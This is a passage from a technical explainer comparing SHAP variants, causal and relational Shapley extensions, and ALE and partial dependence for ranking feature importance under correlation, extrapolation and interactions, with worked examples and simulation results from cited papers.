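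Papers from 2026 do not agree on which version to use. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* holds that the marginal and conditional versions target different quantities and that neither is better in general. It uses the conditional version because its question is which features carry information about the prediction. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard and sets the marginal one aside without arguing against it. Sarpong and Commey take neither side, arguing that every attribution method makes assumptions and that studies should state which value function they used.

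### Adding causal knowledge

Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values in 2020, which fill in unknown features according to what would happen if someone changed the known features in the real world. If X₁ causes X₂, setting X₁ changes the distribution of X₂, but setting X₂ does not affect X₁. The value function is again E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], but "do" here means acting on the features themselves, whereas Janzing and colleagues use it for overwriting the program's inputs.

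*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes another approach, which uses only the orders in which causes are added before their effects. A cause therefore also gets credit for the influence it has through its effects. This approach gives up Shapley's symmetry property.

A model that simply outputs X₂ shows the differences. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and a case has x₁ = x₂ = 2, so the prediction is 2 above average. If X₁ causes X₂, setting X₁ to 2 raises the expected value of X₂ to 1.8. Averaging over both feature orders gives X₁ half of this, or 0.9. Allowing only the order with X₁ first gives X₁ the full 1.8.

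| Method | Causal assumption | Credit for X₁ | Credit for X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | None | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional SHAP | None | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Causal Shapley values | X₁ causes X₂ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Causal Shapley values | X₂ causes X₁, or a third factor causes both | 0 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | X₁ causes X₂ | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | X₂ causes X₁ | 0 | 2 |

The model and the data are the same in every row, so the data alone can't determine which causal result is right. Asymmetric Shapley values require the analyst to know which features come before which. Causal Shapley values also require an estimate of how the other features would respond if one feature changed.

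Causal Shapley values don't help with the radius and perimeter of a nucleus. Both are measured from the same outline, so neither causes the other. When features are correlated through a shared cause like this, causal Shapley values equal the marginal ones, because the calculation treats the radius as if it could change without changing the perimeter.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize both marginal and conditional SHAP in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. They argue that marginal SHAP misses the influence X₁ has through X₂, and that conditional SHAP credits an effect with its cause's influence. Their method, DAG-SHAP, needs a complete causal graph of the features, with arrows from causes to effects and no cycles, and a way to simulate each feature from its causes.

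DAG-SHAP assigns credit to each arrow in the causal graph, then adds up the credit for all arrows that leave a feature. If X₁ affects the output both directly and through X₂, it has two outgoing arrows, and the calculation can fix the value that X₁ passes to X₂ while the direct effect of X₁ still varies. DAG-SHAP gives the same result as asymmetric Shapley values in the example above, but the two can differ when features interact. Asymmetric Shapley values always add a cause to a coalition before its effect, so the cause gets no credit for what it adds once the effect is known.

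Sun and colleagues illustrate DAG-SHAP with f = max(X₁, X₂), where X₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and X₂ is the sum of X₁ and an independent draw from the same distribution. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, they report credits of 1.5 for X₁ and 0.5 for X₂, and conclude that the cause, X₁, rightly gets more. But they measure these credits from an output of 0, and the average output is 1. Measured from that average, DAG-SHAP's credits are 0.5 for each feature, while causal Shapley values give 0.25 to X₁ and 0.75 to X₂. DAG-SHAP still gives the cause more credit than causal Shapley values do, but no more than it gives X₂.

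### Features computed from other features

Some collinear features are related by an exact rule. A table of loan applicants may contain both age and a life stage derived from it, such as "young", "middle" or "older". Marginal SHAP can pair an age of 35 with the stage "older". *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) proposes a method that finds such rules in a database and excludes combinations that break them. Across the datasets tested, ordinary SHAP software broke at least one rule in 64% to 74% of coalitions on average, depending on the estimation method.

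In an example from Lee and colleagues, a lender refused an applicant aged 35. Marginal SHAP ranked life stage as the most important feature, with a value of 0.23, while RelShap gave it zero and ranked age first. The researchers calculated both results over every coalition, so sampling error did not cause the difference.

Lee and colleagues then tested the methods on a function whose behavior they knew. It returned 1 for applicants over 50 and 0 for the rest, plus an extra amount only when age and life stage contradicted each other. No real applicant triggered the extra amount, but 31.8% of the coalitions in marginal SHAP did. As they increased the extra amount, marginal SHAP ranked life stage above age more often. Conditional SHAP produced contradictions in 4.8% of coalitions and was less sensitive to the extra amount, but it still ranked life stage first for a substantial share of applicants.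 RelShap produced no contradictions and always ranked age first.

The contradictions in conditional SHAP were estimation errors, because an exact conditional distribution gives impossible pairs a probability of zero. But even exact conditional SHAP would not always put age first. If everyone in the stage "older" is over 50, knowing an applicant's stage is enough to determine the output, just as knowing their age is, so the two features get equal credit. Counting age as the right answer assumes that a feature's importance should reflect how the function uses it, and the test also excludes impossible inputs.

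Lee and colleagues call RelShap "orthogonal" to the dispute because its rules can be combined with either way of filling in features. It uses marginal filling by default. It assumes that the rules are correct, but rules inferred from a small dataset may not hold in general. Where no exact rule exists, as with the radius and perimeter of real nuclei, RelShap with its default setting would be the same as ordinary marginal SHAP.

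## How ALE measures a feature's effect

ALE was designed to improve on two older plots that show how a model's average output varies with one feature. The two plots use different values for the other features. A partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, uses the other features' values from all cases, so its height at x₁ is E[f(x₁, X_rest)]. This is SHAP's marginal value function when only X₁ is known. A marginal plot, despite its name, uses only cases whose X₁ is close to x₁. Its height is E[f(X) | X₁ = x₁], which is SHAP's conditional value function when only X₁ is known.

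### Partial dependence and marginal plots

Let f = X₁ + 2X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. Using the value functions worked out earlier for a linear model, the partial dependence plot for X₁ is the line x₁, whose slope is X₁'s coefficient, and the marginal plot is x₁ + 1.8x₁ = 2.8x₁. Nearly two-thirds of the marginal plot's slope comes from X₂. The marginal plot for X₂ has a slope of 2.9, so the two features look almost equally influential even though X₂'s coefficient is twice X₁'s. Like conditional SHAP, a marginal plot can also show an effect for a feature the model does not use. Apley compares this fault to omitted-variable bias, in which a regression on one variable also picks up the effects of correlated variables it leaves out.

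Partial dependence gives the right answer here only because the formula x₁ + 2x₂ holds everywhere. Suppose a fitted model follows that formula but adds 5 whenever x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 2, which happens in only about four real cases in a million. At x₁ = 2, partial dependence pairs this value with the X₂ of every case and averages the predictions. Half of those X₂ values are below 0 and trigger the extra 5, which raises the plot's height from 2 to 4.5.

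Apley showed both faults with a regression tree. The training data were 200 points close to the line x₂ = x₁, and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². The partial dependence plot for X₁ was much too high at small x₁, because the tree's outputs were too high in a corner of the feature space that contained no data. The marginal plots for the two features nearly coincided, while the ALE curves stayed close to the true line and parabola. Apley then added noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 fresh samples. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, but many of the partial dependence plots were far off.

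Partial dependence sometimes works on real data. Apley also trained a boosted-tree model on census records of 30,162 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and the model's partial dependence plots were nearly identical to its ALE plots.

### From small steps to a curve

Like a marginal plot, ALE uses realistic values of the other features, but it averages changes in the output instead of the output itself. For a differentiable model, the ALE curve of feature j is

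ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z] dz − constant,

where the integral runs from z₀, a point just below the smallest observed value, up to x. At each value z, ALE takes the cases with Xⱼ = z and averages the slope of f with respect to xⱼ. It then accumulates these average slopes from z₀ to x. The constant makes the curve average zero over the data.

For f = X₁ + 2X₂, the slope with respect to x₁ is 1 everywhere, so the ALE curve for X₁ is the line x₁. In the model with the extra 5, the output jumps where x₁ exceeds x₂ by exactly 2. Hardly any cases lie there, so the jump raises the ALE curve at x₁ = 2 by only about 0.001.

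Software estimates the curve from a finite set of cases:

1. Cut the feature's range into K bins at its quantiles, so that each bin holds about the same number of cases.
2. For each case, compute the output with the feature at the lower edge of its bin and again at the upper edge, leaving the other features unchanged.
3. Average the differences between the two outputs within each bin.
4. Add up these averages from left to right.
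5. Subtract the mean of the resulting curve over the data.

The same procedure works for tree-based models, whose output changes in jumps, because it needs only differences, not derivatives. The table shows the procedure applied to X₁ in the model f = X₁X₂, with six cases and three bins whose edges are 0, 1, 2 and 3. A value on an edge belongs to the bin below that edge.

| Case | Bin | x₁ | x₂ | Output at lower edge | Output at upper edge | Difference |
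|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 to 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 to 2 | 2.0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| E | 2 to 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| F | 2 to 3 | 3.0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The average differences in the three bins are 1, 2 and 3, so the curve reaches 1, 3 and 6 at their upper edges. Apley's formula gives every case the height at the upper edge of its bin. The mean height is then 3.33, and subtracting it from the three heights leaves −2.33, −0.33 and 2.67.

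ALE needs two model outputs per case, regardless of the number of bins, whereas partial dependence needs one output per case for every point on its curve. On the census data, an ALE plot with 500 bins took about nine seconds, and a partial dependence plot with 100 points took about nine minutes.

The categories of a feature such as occupation have no natural order, so Zhu and Apley place categories next to each other when their cases have similar values of the other features. This keeps the artificial inputs realistic, but it makes the curve depend on the chosen order.

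### Additive recovery

If a feature enters the model only as its own added term, ALE returns that term exactly, apart from a constant. To see why, write the model as f(x) = fⱼ(xⱼ) + h(x_rest). For a case in the bin from a to b, the difference between the two outputs is

[fⱼ(b) + h(x_rest)] − [fⱼ(a) + h(x_rest)] = fⱼ(b) − fⱼ(a).

The other features' terms cancel because both outputs are computed with the same values for those features. Adding up the differences across bins up to a bin edge x gives fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(z₀), regardless of how correlated the features are.

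Partial dependence has the same property if the model is additive everywhere. ALE only requires the model to be additive near the data, because it doesn't use the model's outputs elsewhere.

In a linear model, the ALE curve for Xⱼ is the line bⱼxⱼ, shifted to average zero. The feature's ALE importance is the standard deviation of this curve, which equals |bⱼ| times the standard deviation of Xⱼ. For f = X₁ + 2X₂, where both features have standard deviation 1, the importances are 1 and 2 at any correlation. Changing a feature's units from centimetres to millimetres does not affect its importance, because the coefficient becomes ten times smaller and the standard deviation ten times larger.

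ALE also distinguishes the three models, even though they all give each patient the same score. The ALE importance of radius is 1 in the model r, 0 in the model p and 2 in the model 3p − 2r, where the ALE curve for radius slopes downwards. Like marginal SHAP, ALE measures the effect of changing the radius while the perimeter stays the same. ALE changes the radius in small steps, but if the two features are perfectly correlated, even a small step produces a combination that no patient has.

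### From a curve to a ranking

Zhu and Apley define the main-effect score as the variance of the ALE curve over the data, but report its square root, the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the model's output. Both give the same ranking of features, though other summaries of the same curves can change it.

Suppose feature A's curve is flat for 99% of cases and 10 units higher for the remaining 1%, and feature B's curve is at −1 for half the cases and 1 for the other half.

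| Summary of the curve | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Variance | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Range | 10 | 2 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.20 | 1.00 |

A has a much larger range than B because the range doesn't account for how few cases fall in the high part of A's curve. B has a much larger mean absolute value, and the two standard deviations are nearly equal. An analyst looking for features with large effects on a few people might therefore prefer the range, but it depends heavily on the ends of the curve, where data are often sparse.

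Okoli (2024), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, proposes summarising an ALE curve by its range and its deviation. The ALE range gives the curve's lowest and highest points, and the ALE deviation is the curve's mean absolute value, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. The ALE deviation is closer to the usual SHAP importance, which is also a mean absolute value, so comparing these two avoids ranking differences that come only from how each method summarises its values.

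Okoli also converts both summaries to percentiles of the outcome, so that analysts can compare them across datasets. In a model of schools' average mathematics scores, which run from 2 to 20, the ALE curve for a school's mean socioeconomic status ranges from −6.8 to 2.6, with an ALE deviation of 1.06. On the percentile scale, the curve ranges from 46 points below the median to 33 above it, and the average deviation is about 13 points.

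### Interactions and total-effect scores

ALE importance can miss interactions, because effects in opposite directions cancel when ALE averages them. Suppose f = X₁X₂ and the two features are independent and standard normal. Raising X₁ increases the output when X₂ is positive and decreases it when X₂ is negative. The average change is zero, and the same is true for X₂, so both ALE curves are flat and both features have an importance of 0, even though together they determine the output.

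Zhu and Apley found a less extreme case in hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They trained a neural network on ten features to predict the logarithm of the number of rentals. The working-day indicator ranked fifth by main effect, with a score of 0.09. It interacted strongly with the hour, because rentals peaked at rush hour on working days but not on other days. When the score included interactions, the working-day indicator ranked second, at 0.56, and the holiday indicator moved from last place to fifth.

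One way to include interactions is to compute an ALE surface for each pair of features and add the surfaces that involve a given feature to its main-effect curve. The variance of this sum still leaves out interactions among three or more features. Zhu and Apley cover interactions of every order by keeping the individual differences, or local effects, instead of averaging them. They link one local effect from each bin into a path, so a feature has many curves instead of one. They then shift the paths so that all are zero at the same value of the feature, chosen to minimize the overall variance. Their total-effect score is the standard deviation over all cases and paths.

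Zhu and Apley offer two ways to form the paths. One uses quantile paths, which link local effects of the same rank, so the smallest effect in each bin goes into one path, the next smallest into another, and so on. In the six-case table, the two quantile paths are 0, 1, 2 and 2, 3, 4. Adding up the effects along each path and shifting both paths to zero at x₁ = 2 gives heights of −1, 0, 2 and −3, 0, 4. The six heights have a standard deviation of 2.21, compared with 2.05 for the ALE curve.

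The total-effect variance equals the main-effect variance plus the average variance between paths at a given value of the feature. In the example, this is 4.22 + 0.67 = 4.89. Zhu and Apley prove that the total-effect score is never smaller than the main-effect score, and that the two are equal only if the feature has no interactions.

However, noise in the fitted model can look like an interaction when quantile paths are used. Suppose a model should rise by 1 in each bin for every case, but small errors change the local effects of cases A to F to 0, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 2. The ALE curve still rises by 1 per bin, and its standard deviation is 0.82. But one quantile path gets all the zeros and the other gets all the twos, so the errors accumulate and the total-effect score is 1.15.

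Connected paths reduce this problem by linking cases with similar values of the other features. With only one other feature, the paths follow the order of its values. The path through A, C and E then has local effects of 0, 2 and 0, and the path through B, D and F has 2, 0 and 2. The errors partly cancel, and the score falls to 1.00. In the original table, both methods link the same cases, so the score still includes all of the real interaction.

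With more than two features, Zhu and Apley form connected paths by repeatedly splitting the cases in every bin into two groups. Each split uses the same feature in all bins and divides the cases in each bin at that feature's median. The algorithm chooses the feature for which the average local effects in the two groups differ most. It stops when each group has one case per bin, and the cases in each group form a path. These splits tend to link cases that are similar in the features that matter for the interaction.

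Zhu and Apley compared the two kinds of path in a simulation with 10,000 cases. One feature, X₃, had a correlation of 0.9 with another feature but appeared in the true function only in a term of its own, so its main-effect and total-effect scores should have been equal.

| Model | Main effect of X₃ | Total effect, quantile paths | Total effect, connected paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.139 | 1.140 | 1.140 |
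| Boosted trees | 1.155 | 1.322 | 1.169 |
| Random forest | 1.218 | 1.773 | 1.237 |

The quantile score was much too high for the random forest, whose output is less smooth than the neural network's. Using connected paths removed most of the excess.

### Limits on reading an ALE curve

An ALE curve joins local effects from different groups of cases, so it may not describe what would happen to any one case across the whole range. In the six-case table, the curve rises by 1, then 2, then 3, so it bends upwards. But the output for each case is a straight line in x₁ with slope x₂. Raising x₁ from 0 to 3 would leave case A's output at 0 but increase case F's by 12. The curve bends because cases with a larger x₁ tend to have a larger x₂, and so a steeper slope.

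The slope of the ALE curve at a given point is the average effect of a small change in the feature on cases near that point. The difference between two distant points on the curve is the effect of the larger change on a single case only if the feature has no interactions. Path-based scores have the same limit, because each path also joins different cases.

In *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Grömping (2020) considers this a serious defect. The paper uses the model f = 200 + X₁ − 0.5X₂ + 0.1X₁X₂, where X₁ has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and X₂ has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. The partial dependence plot for X₂ is a straight line with slope 0.5 at any correlation between the features. The ALE curve matches that line only if the features are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, its slope rises from 0.14 at x₂ = 40 to 0.86 at x₂ = 60, and at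 a correlation of −0.9 it falls from 0.86 to 0.14. The function is the same each time, but ALE attributes part of the interaction to the main effect of X₂.

Apley had already defended this behaviour with the example f = X₁X₂, where the features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The ALE curve for X₁ is ρ(x₁² − 1)/2 (the first version of Apley's paper omits the division by 2), while partial dependence is zero at any correlation. Apley argues that if ρ is large and positive, raising X₁ usually increases the output when X₁ is positive and decreases it when X₁ is negative, so a U-shaped curve may be more informative than a flat line. Apley also calls the debate "largely academic", since one should not interpret main effects alone when interactions are strong.

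Grömping replies that the same reasoning would excuse marginal plots, which also include effects of correlated features. The comparison is fair for features that interact, but ALE avoids the worst fault of marginal plots, which is that they can show an effect for a feature the model doesn't use. Changing such a feature never changes the output, so its ALE curve is flat. Grömping's objection also doesn't apply to additive models, where ALE and partial dependence agree.

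Grömping recommends partial dependence plots together with curves for individual cases. If features are strongly correlated, Grömping suggests grouping the cases by the correlated feature and drawing a partial dependence curve for each group, only over the range found in that group. This shows an interaction more clearly than a single curve and reduces extrapolation. But Grömping's simulations show why ordinary partial dependence can be a poor substitute for ALE. With a correlation of −0.9, one random forest accounted for 95% of the variance in its training data, yet its partial dependence plot for X₂ was almost flat. The ALE curve had roughly the right slope in the middle of the range.

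Zhu and Apley (2025) do not discuss Grömping's objection, which matters for rankings as well as plots. For f = X₁X₂, each feature's ALE importance rises from 0 when the features are uncorrelated to 0.64 when their correlation is 0.9. Over the same range, the total-effect score falls from 1 to 0.77.

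## Why the two rankings differ for one fixed model

In a linear model with standardised, normally distributed inputs, marginal SHAP and ALE rank the features in the same order at any correlation below 1. For a feature with coefficient bⱼ, the marginal SHAP value and the height of the ALE curve are both bⱼxⱼ. The feature's root-mean-square SHAP value and ALE importance are therefore both |bⱼ|, as Zhu and Apley show for two correlated features and a third independent one. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.80|bⱼ|, which gives the same order. At a correlation of exactly 1, changing either feature alone produces an input that never occurs, so both methods depend entirely on such inputs.

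Marginal SHAP and ALE also agree for every additive model, f = g₁(X₁) + … + g_d(X_d). When feature j joins a coalition in marginal SHAP, the value gⱼ(xⱼ) replaces the average of gⱼ over all cases, and the other terms stay the same. The SHAP value is therefore gⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of gⱼ, which is the height of the ALE curve at xⱼ.

If exact SHAP and ALE scores rank features differently, at least one of four things must be true: the SHAP values are conditional, the model is additive near the data but not elsewhere, features interact within the data region, or the two scores summarise their values differently.

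### A conditional value function

Conditional SHAP can rank a feature the model doesn't use above one it does, as it did in the model X₁ + 0.4X₃. ALE assigns the unused feature an effect of zero.

However, exact conditional SHAP can't reverse the order of two correlated features in a linear model with normal inputs. Suppose X₁ and X₂ have coefficients b₁ and b₂ and a correlation of ρ, and the other features are independent of them. From Zhu and Apley's formulas, the mean squares of their conditional SHAP values differ by

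(b₁² − b₂²)(1 − ρ²).

For marginal SHAP and squared ALE importance, the two features' scores differ by b₁² − b₂². Conditional SHAP ranks the pair in the same order, but the gap is only 19% as large at a correlation of 0.9 and 2% as large at 0.99, so a small estimation error could reverse the order. Without estimation error, conditional SHAP can change only how the two features rank relative to the others.

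The choice of SHAP setting can change a feature's rank substantially. In *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance*, Wang, Mao and colleagues trained an ensemble of boosted trees on 1,470 employee records to predict who would leave. Marginal SHAP ranked satisfaction with the work environment third of 52 features. The same feature ranked 27th under TreeSHAP's "tree-path dependent" setting, which approximates conditional averages from the number of training cases that reached each leaf.

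Wang and colleagues suggest that the credit went to three job roles correlated with environment satisfaction, but they report correlations of only about 0.01, so collinearity is an unlikely explanation. They also prefer marginal SHAP because it agrees better with permutation importance, which they treat as the ground truth even though it also has problems with correlated features.

### Outputs where there are no data

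The rankings can also differ because of outputs that no real case would ever produce. Let X₁ and X₂ be standard normal with a correlation of 0.95, and let

f = X₁ + X₂, plus 10 when X₁ > 1 and X₂ < −1.

Fewer than one case in a billion meets both conditions, so even a very large test set of real data would almost certainly not reveal the extra 10 that distinguishes the model from X₁ + X₂.

ALE gives both features an importance of 1. The curve for X₁ could jump at x₁ = 1 only if some cases with x₁ near 1 had x₂ below −1, and practically none do. The same applies to X₂.

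Marginal SHAP does evaluate the model in the empty corner, where x₁ is above 1 and x₂ is below −1. When only X₁ is known and it is above 1, marginal SHAP fills in x₂ from all cases, about 15.9% of which have x₂ below −1. These low values raise the average output by 1.59. The same increase occurs when only X₂ is known and it is below −1.

| Known features | Average output in marginal SHAP |
|---|---|
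| None | 0 |
| X₁ | x₁, plus 1.59 if x₁ > 1 |
| X₂ | x₂, plus 1.59 if x₂ < −1 |
| Both, for a real case | x₁ + x₂ |

When x₁ = x₂ = 1.5 and X₁ comes first, X₁ adds 3.09, and X₂ then adds −0.09 because knowing X₂ rules out the corner. If X₂ comes first, each feature adds 1.5. Averaging over the two orders gives 2.29 for X₁ and 0.71 for X₂, although their values and coefficients are equal. Each average differs from 1.5 by 0.79, half of 1.59, because the corner affects only one of the two orders.

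For any real case, the SHAP values are

φ₁ = x₁ + 0.79[x₁ > 1] − 0.79[x₂ < −1]

φ₂ = x₂ − 0.79[x₁ > 1] + 0.79[x₂ < −1],

where a bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

The two features are nearly always high together or low together. The shift raises φ₁ when both are high and lowers it when both are low, so the values for X₁ move away from zero at both ends, while those for X₂ move towards zero. Each end contains 15.9% of the cases, so the mean absolute value rises by 2 × 0.159 × 0.79, or 0.25, for X₁, from 0.80 to 1.05, and falls to 0.55 for X₂. The root mean squares are 1.40 for X₁ and 0.67 for X₂, so using the same summary as ALE would not restore the tie.

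Changing the extra 10 to −10 would swap the two SHAP scores, again without changing any prediction that matters. If X₂ had a coefficient of 1.2, ALE would rank it first (1.2 against 1), but marginal SHAP would still rank X₁ first (1.05 against about 0.71).

Borgonovo and colleagues found a more extreme case in the Boston Housing data, which has 506 records and 13 features. They fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, and it had the highest test R² of the three models they selected, about 0.92. For one house worth $8,800, the model predicted $6,000, but the SHAP value of the property-tax rate was $448,000. The average house was worth about $22,500, so the other features' SHAP values had to total roughly −$465,000. The model predicted prices near −$1 million for some of the artificial inputs used in the SHAP calculation.

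The same SHAP analysis showed little effect of extrapolation for a neural network and a random forest. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, suggest that tree models might be less affected because a tree's output can't go beyond the values in its leaves, whereas a smooth function can rise or fall without limit. They did not test this explanation, and a bounded output can still be wrong enough to change a ranking.

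### Interactions

Interactions can reverse a ranking even if the features are uncorrelated. One example is f = X₁X₂ + 0.4X₃, where all three features are standard normal, X₁ and X₂ have correlation r, and X₃ is independent of both.

Leaving X₃ aside, the average output is r when nothing is known, because that is the average of X₁X₂. If only X₁ is known, marginal SHAP fills in values of X₂ that average zero, so the average output is 0. The same is true if only X₂ is known. X₁ therefore adds −r if it comes first and x₁x₂ if it comes second, which gives

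φ₁ = (x₁x₂ − r)/2.

X₂ gets the same value. The variance of X₁X₂ is 1 + r², so the root-mean-square SHAP value of each feature is √(1 + r²)/2.

The ALE curve for X₁ is r(x₁² − 1)/2, as before. Its standard deviation is |r|/√2, because the variance of X₁² is 2. The score of X₃ is 0.40 under both methods.

| Correlation r | SHAP, X₁ and X₂ | ALE importance, X₁ and X₂ | ALE total effect, X₁ and X₂ | X₃, every score |
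|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

At r = 0.3, SHAP ranks X₁ and X₂ above X₃, but ALE importance ranks them below it. The same reversal occurs at r = 0 and has disappeared by r = 0.9, so collinearity does not cause it. ALE importance for X₁ and X₂ passes 0.40 when r reaches about 0.57.

Plotting each case's SHAP value for X₁ against x₁ would show where the difference comes from. At any given x₁, the average SHAP value is r(x₁² − 1)/2, exactly the height of the ALE curve. Individual cases lie above or below that average because their values of x₂ differ. SHAP importance includes this scatter, while ALE importance measures only the curve:

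(1 + r²)/4 = r²/2 + (1 − r²)/4.

The left side is the mean square of the SHAP values. On the right, r²/2 is the squared ALE importance and (1 − r²)/4 is the scatter. As r approaches 1, x₁ nearly determines x₂ and the scatter shrinks to zero.

The path-based total-effect score also includes interactions, but it doesn't divide them between features. SHAP gives each feature half of the interaction, which divides the squared value by four. The squared total-effect score is r²/2 + (1 − r²), so its scatter term, 1 − r², is four times as large as in SHAP.

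Switching to the total-effect score therefore removes the reversal in this example but can create another. If the coefficient of X₃ is 0.7 and r is 0.3, SHAP ranks X₃ first (0.70 against 0.52), while the total-effect score ranks it last (0.70 against 0.98). So two analysts who both want to include interactions could reach opposite rankings.

Software may offer only an ALE ranking based on first-order effects. *Comparing Different Ranking Methods*, a guide to the Python package scikit-explain, ranks features by the standard deviation of the ALE curve and warns that this covers only those effects.

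### Different summaries of the same values

SHAP importance is usually summarized by a mean absolute value and ALE importance by a standard deviation, and this difference alone can reverse a ranking. For example, let f = 0.75X₁² + X₂, where the features are standard normal with any correlation short of 1. Because the model is additive, each feature's marginal SHAP value for a case equals the height of its ALE curve at that case's feature value.

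| Feature | Standard deviation | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| X₂ | 1.00 | 0.80 |

ALE ranks X₁ first and SHAP ranks X₂ first when each uses its default summary, which is the standard deviation for ALE and the mean absolute value for SHAP. The squared term gives X₁ a few very large values, which affect a standard deviation more than a mean absolute value. The two rankings agree if SHAP uses the root mean square instead, or if ALE uses the mean absolute height.

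The same problem can arise in a linear model with a yes-or-no feature that is rarely "yes". The feature's standard deviation is much larger than its mean absolute value, as with the earlier curve that was flat for 99% of cases.

The choice of summary can also change the SHAP ranking when features interact. In f = X₁X₂ + 0.4X₃ with uncorrelated features, the root mean square of the SHAP values is 0.50 for X₁ and 0.40 for X₃, which puts X₁ clearly ahead. Ranking by mean absolute SHAP value instead puts X₃ barely ahead, at 0.319 against 0.318 for X₁.

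### One hundred neural networks

Zhu and Apley tested how SHAP and ALE scores behave when the model is learned from data. In their first experiment, two features followed the line x₁ = x₂ from 0 to 1, with a little noise added to each, so their correlation was about 0.97. The outcome was x₁ + x₂² plus noise. They drew 200 cases, trained a neural network, computed the scores, and repeated this 100 times with fresh data.

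In the true function, the terms for X₁ and X₂ have standard deviations of 0.293 and 0.304, so the two features should have similar scores. On average, both methods gave them similar scores, but the SHAP scores varied much more from one network to the next.

| Score | X₁, mean (standard deviation) | X₂, mean (standard deviation) | Average gap between X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE importance | 0.288 (0.036) | 0.307 (0.031) | 0.051 |
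| Marginal SHAP, root mean square | 0.301 (0.067) | 0.328 (0.132) | 0.127 |

Zhu and Apley attribute the variation in SHAP scores to extrapolation. Poor accuracy within the data region does not explain it, because the networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed. Retraining can also change how much a network relies on each feature, but that alone should have made the ALE scores vary about as much, because both methods were applied to the same networks.

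In the network with the most lopsided SHAP scores, X₁ scored 0.689 and X₂ scored 0.005, a gap of 0.684. The ALE gap was at most 0.177 (0.202 versus 0.379) in every network, including this one.

That SHAP result deserves some caution. By SHAP's efficiency property, if the exact values for X₂ are nearly all zero, the score for X₁ must be close to the standard deviation of the predictions. For the true function, that standard deviation is about 0.59, well below the score of 0.689. Either the network's predictions were unusually spread out or the estimated SHAP values were inaccurate. The variation across all 100 networks is better evidence than this single result.

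### Three models with the same accuracy

The second experiment was the same 10,000-case simulation as in the comparison of quantile and connected paths. Its four features were all uniform between 0 and 1. X₂ and X₃ had a correlation of 0.9, and X₁ and X₃ had one of 0.2. The true function was

4x₁ + 3.87x₂² + 2.97s(x₃) + 13.86(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5),

where s is an S-shaped curve. X₄ did not appear in it. Zhu and Apley chose the coefficients so that all four terms had the same variance, 4/3. They then trained three kinds of model, each of which had a cross-validated R² of about 0.97.

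The table also includes the exact scores for the true function. For this function, SHAP splits the interaction equally between X₁ and X₂. The total-effect scores use connected paths, and the SHAP scores are root mean squares.

| Function | Score | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | ALE importance | 1.155 | 1.155 | 1.155 | 0 |
| True function | ALE total effect | 1.633 | 1.633 | 1.155 | 0 |
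| True function | Marginal SHAP | 1.291 | 1.291 | 1.155 | 0 |
| Neural network | ALE importance | 1.156 | 1.174 | 1.139 | 0.014 |
| Neural network | ALE total effect | 1.633 | 1.633 | 1.140 | 0.021 |
| Neural network | Marginal SHAP | 1.311 | 1.336 | 1.130 | 0.014 |
| Boosted trees | ALE importance | 1.176 | 1.150 | 1.155 | 0.023 |
| Boosted trees | ALE total effect | 1.652 | 1.564 | 1.169 | 0.036 |
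| Boosted trees | Marginal SHAP | 1.301 | 1.200 | 1.230 | 0.035 |
| Random forest | ALE importance | 1.208 | 1.188 | 1.218 | 0.009 |
| Random forest | ALE total effect | 1.685 | 1.648 | 1.237 | 0.041 |
| Random forest | Marginal SHAP | 1.276 | 1.049 | 1.370 | 0.017 |

For the neural network, the SHAP scores are close to those for the true function. For the random forest, SHAP gives X₂ 1.049 instead of 1.291 and X₃ 1.370 instead of 1.155, so X₃ ranks first instead of third. The boosted trees show a smaller shift in the same direction.

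The credit moves mostly within the correlated pair, as it did in the example with the empty corner. The SHAP scores for X₂ and X₃ add up to 2.47 for the neural network, 2.43 for the boosted trees and 2.42 for the random forest. Random sampling error in the SHAP values would tend to raise a root mean square, so it can't easily explain the low score for X₂. Zhu and Apley also tested the models on data with independent features, where many points lay outside the original data region. The boosted trees and especially the random forest were much less accurate on this data than the neural network, which supports extrapolation as the cause.

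SHAP and ALE importance rank the four features in the same order for each model: X₂, X₁, X₃, X₄ for the neural network; X₁, X₃, X₂, X₄ for the boosted trees; and X₃, X₁, X₂, X₄ for the random forest. These rankings alone are misleading, because the ALE importances of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are within about 3% of one another, so their order means little. For the random forest, however, the SHAP score of X₃ is 31% higher than that of X₂. The clear reversal is between SHAP and the total-effect score, which ranks X₃ third for all three models.

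### Working days and bicycle rentals
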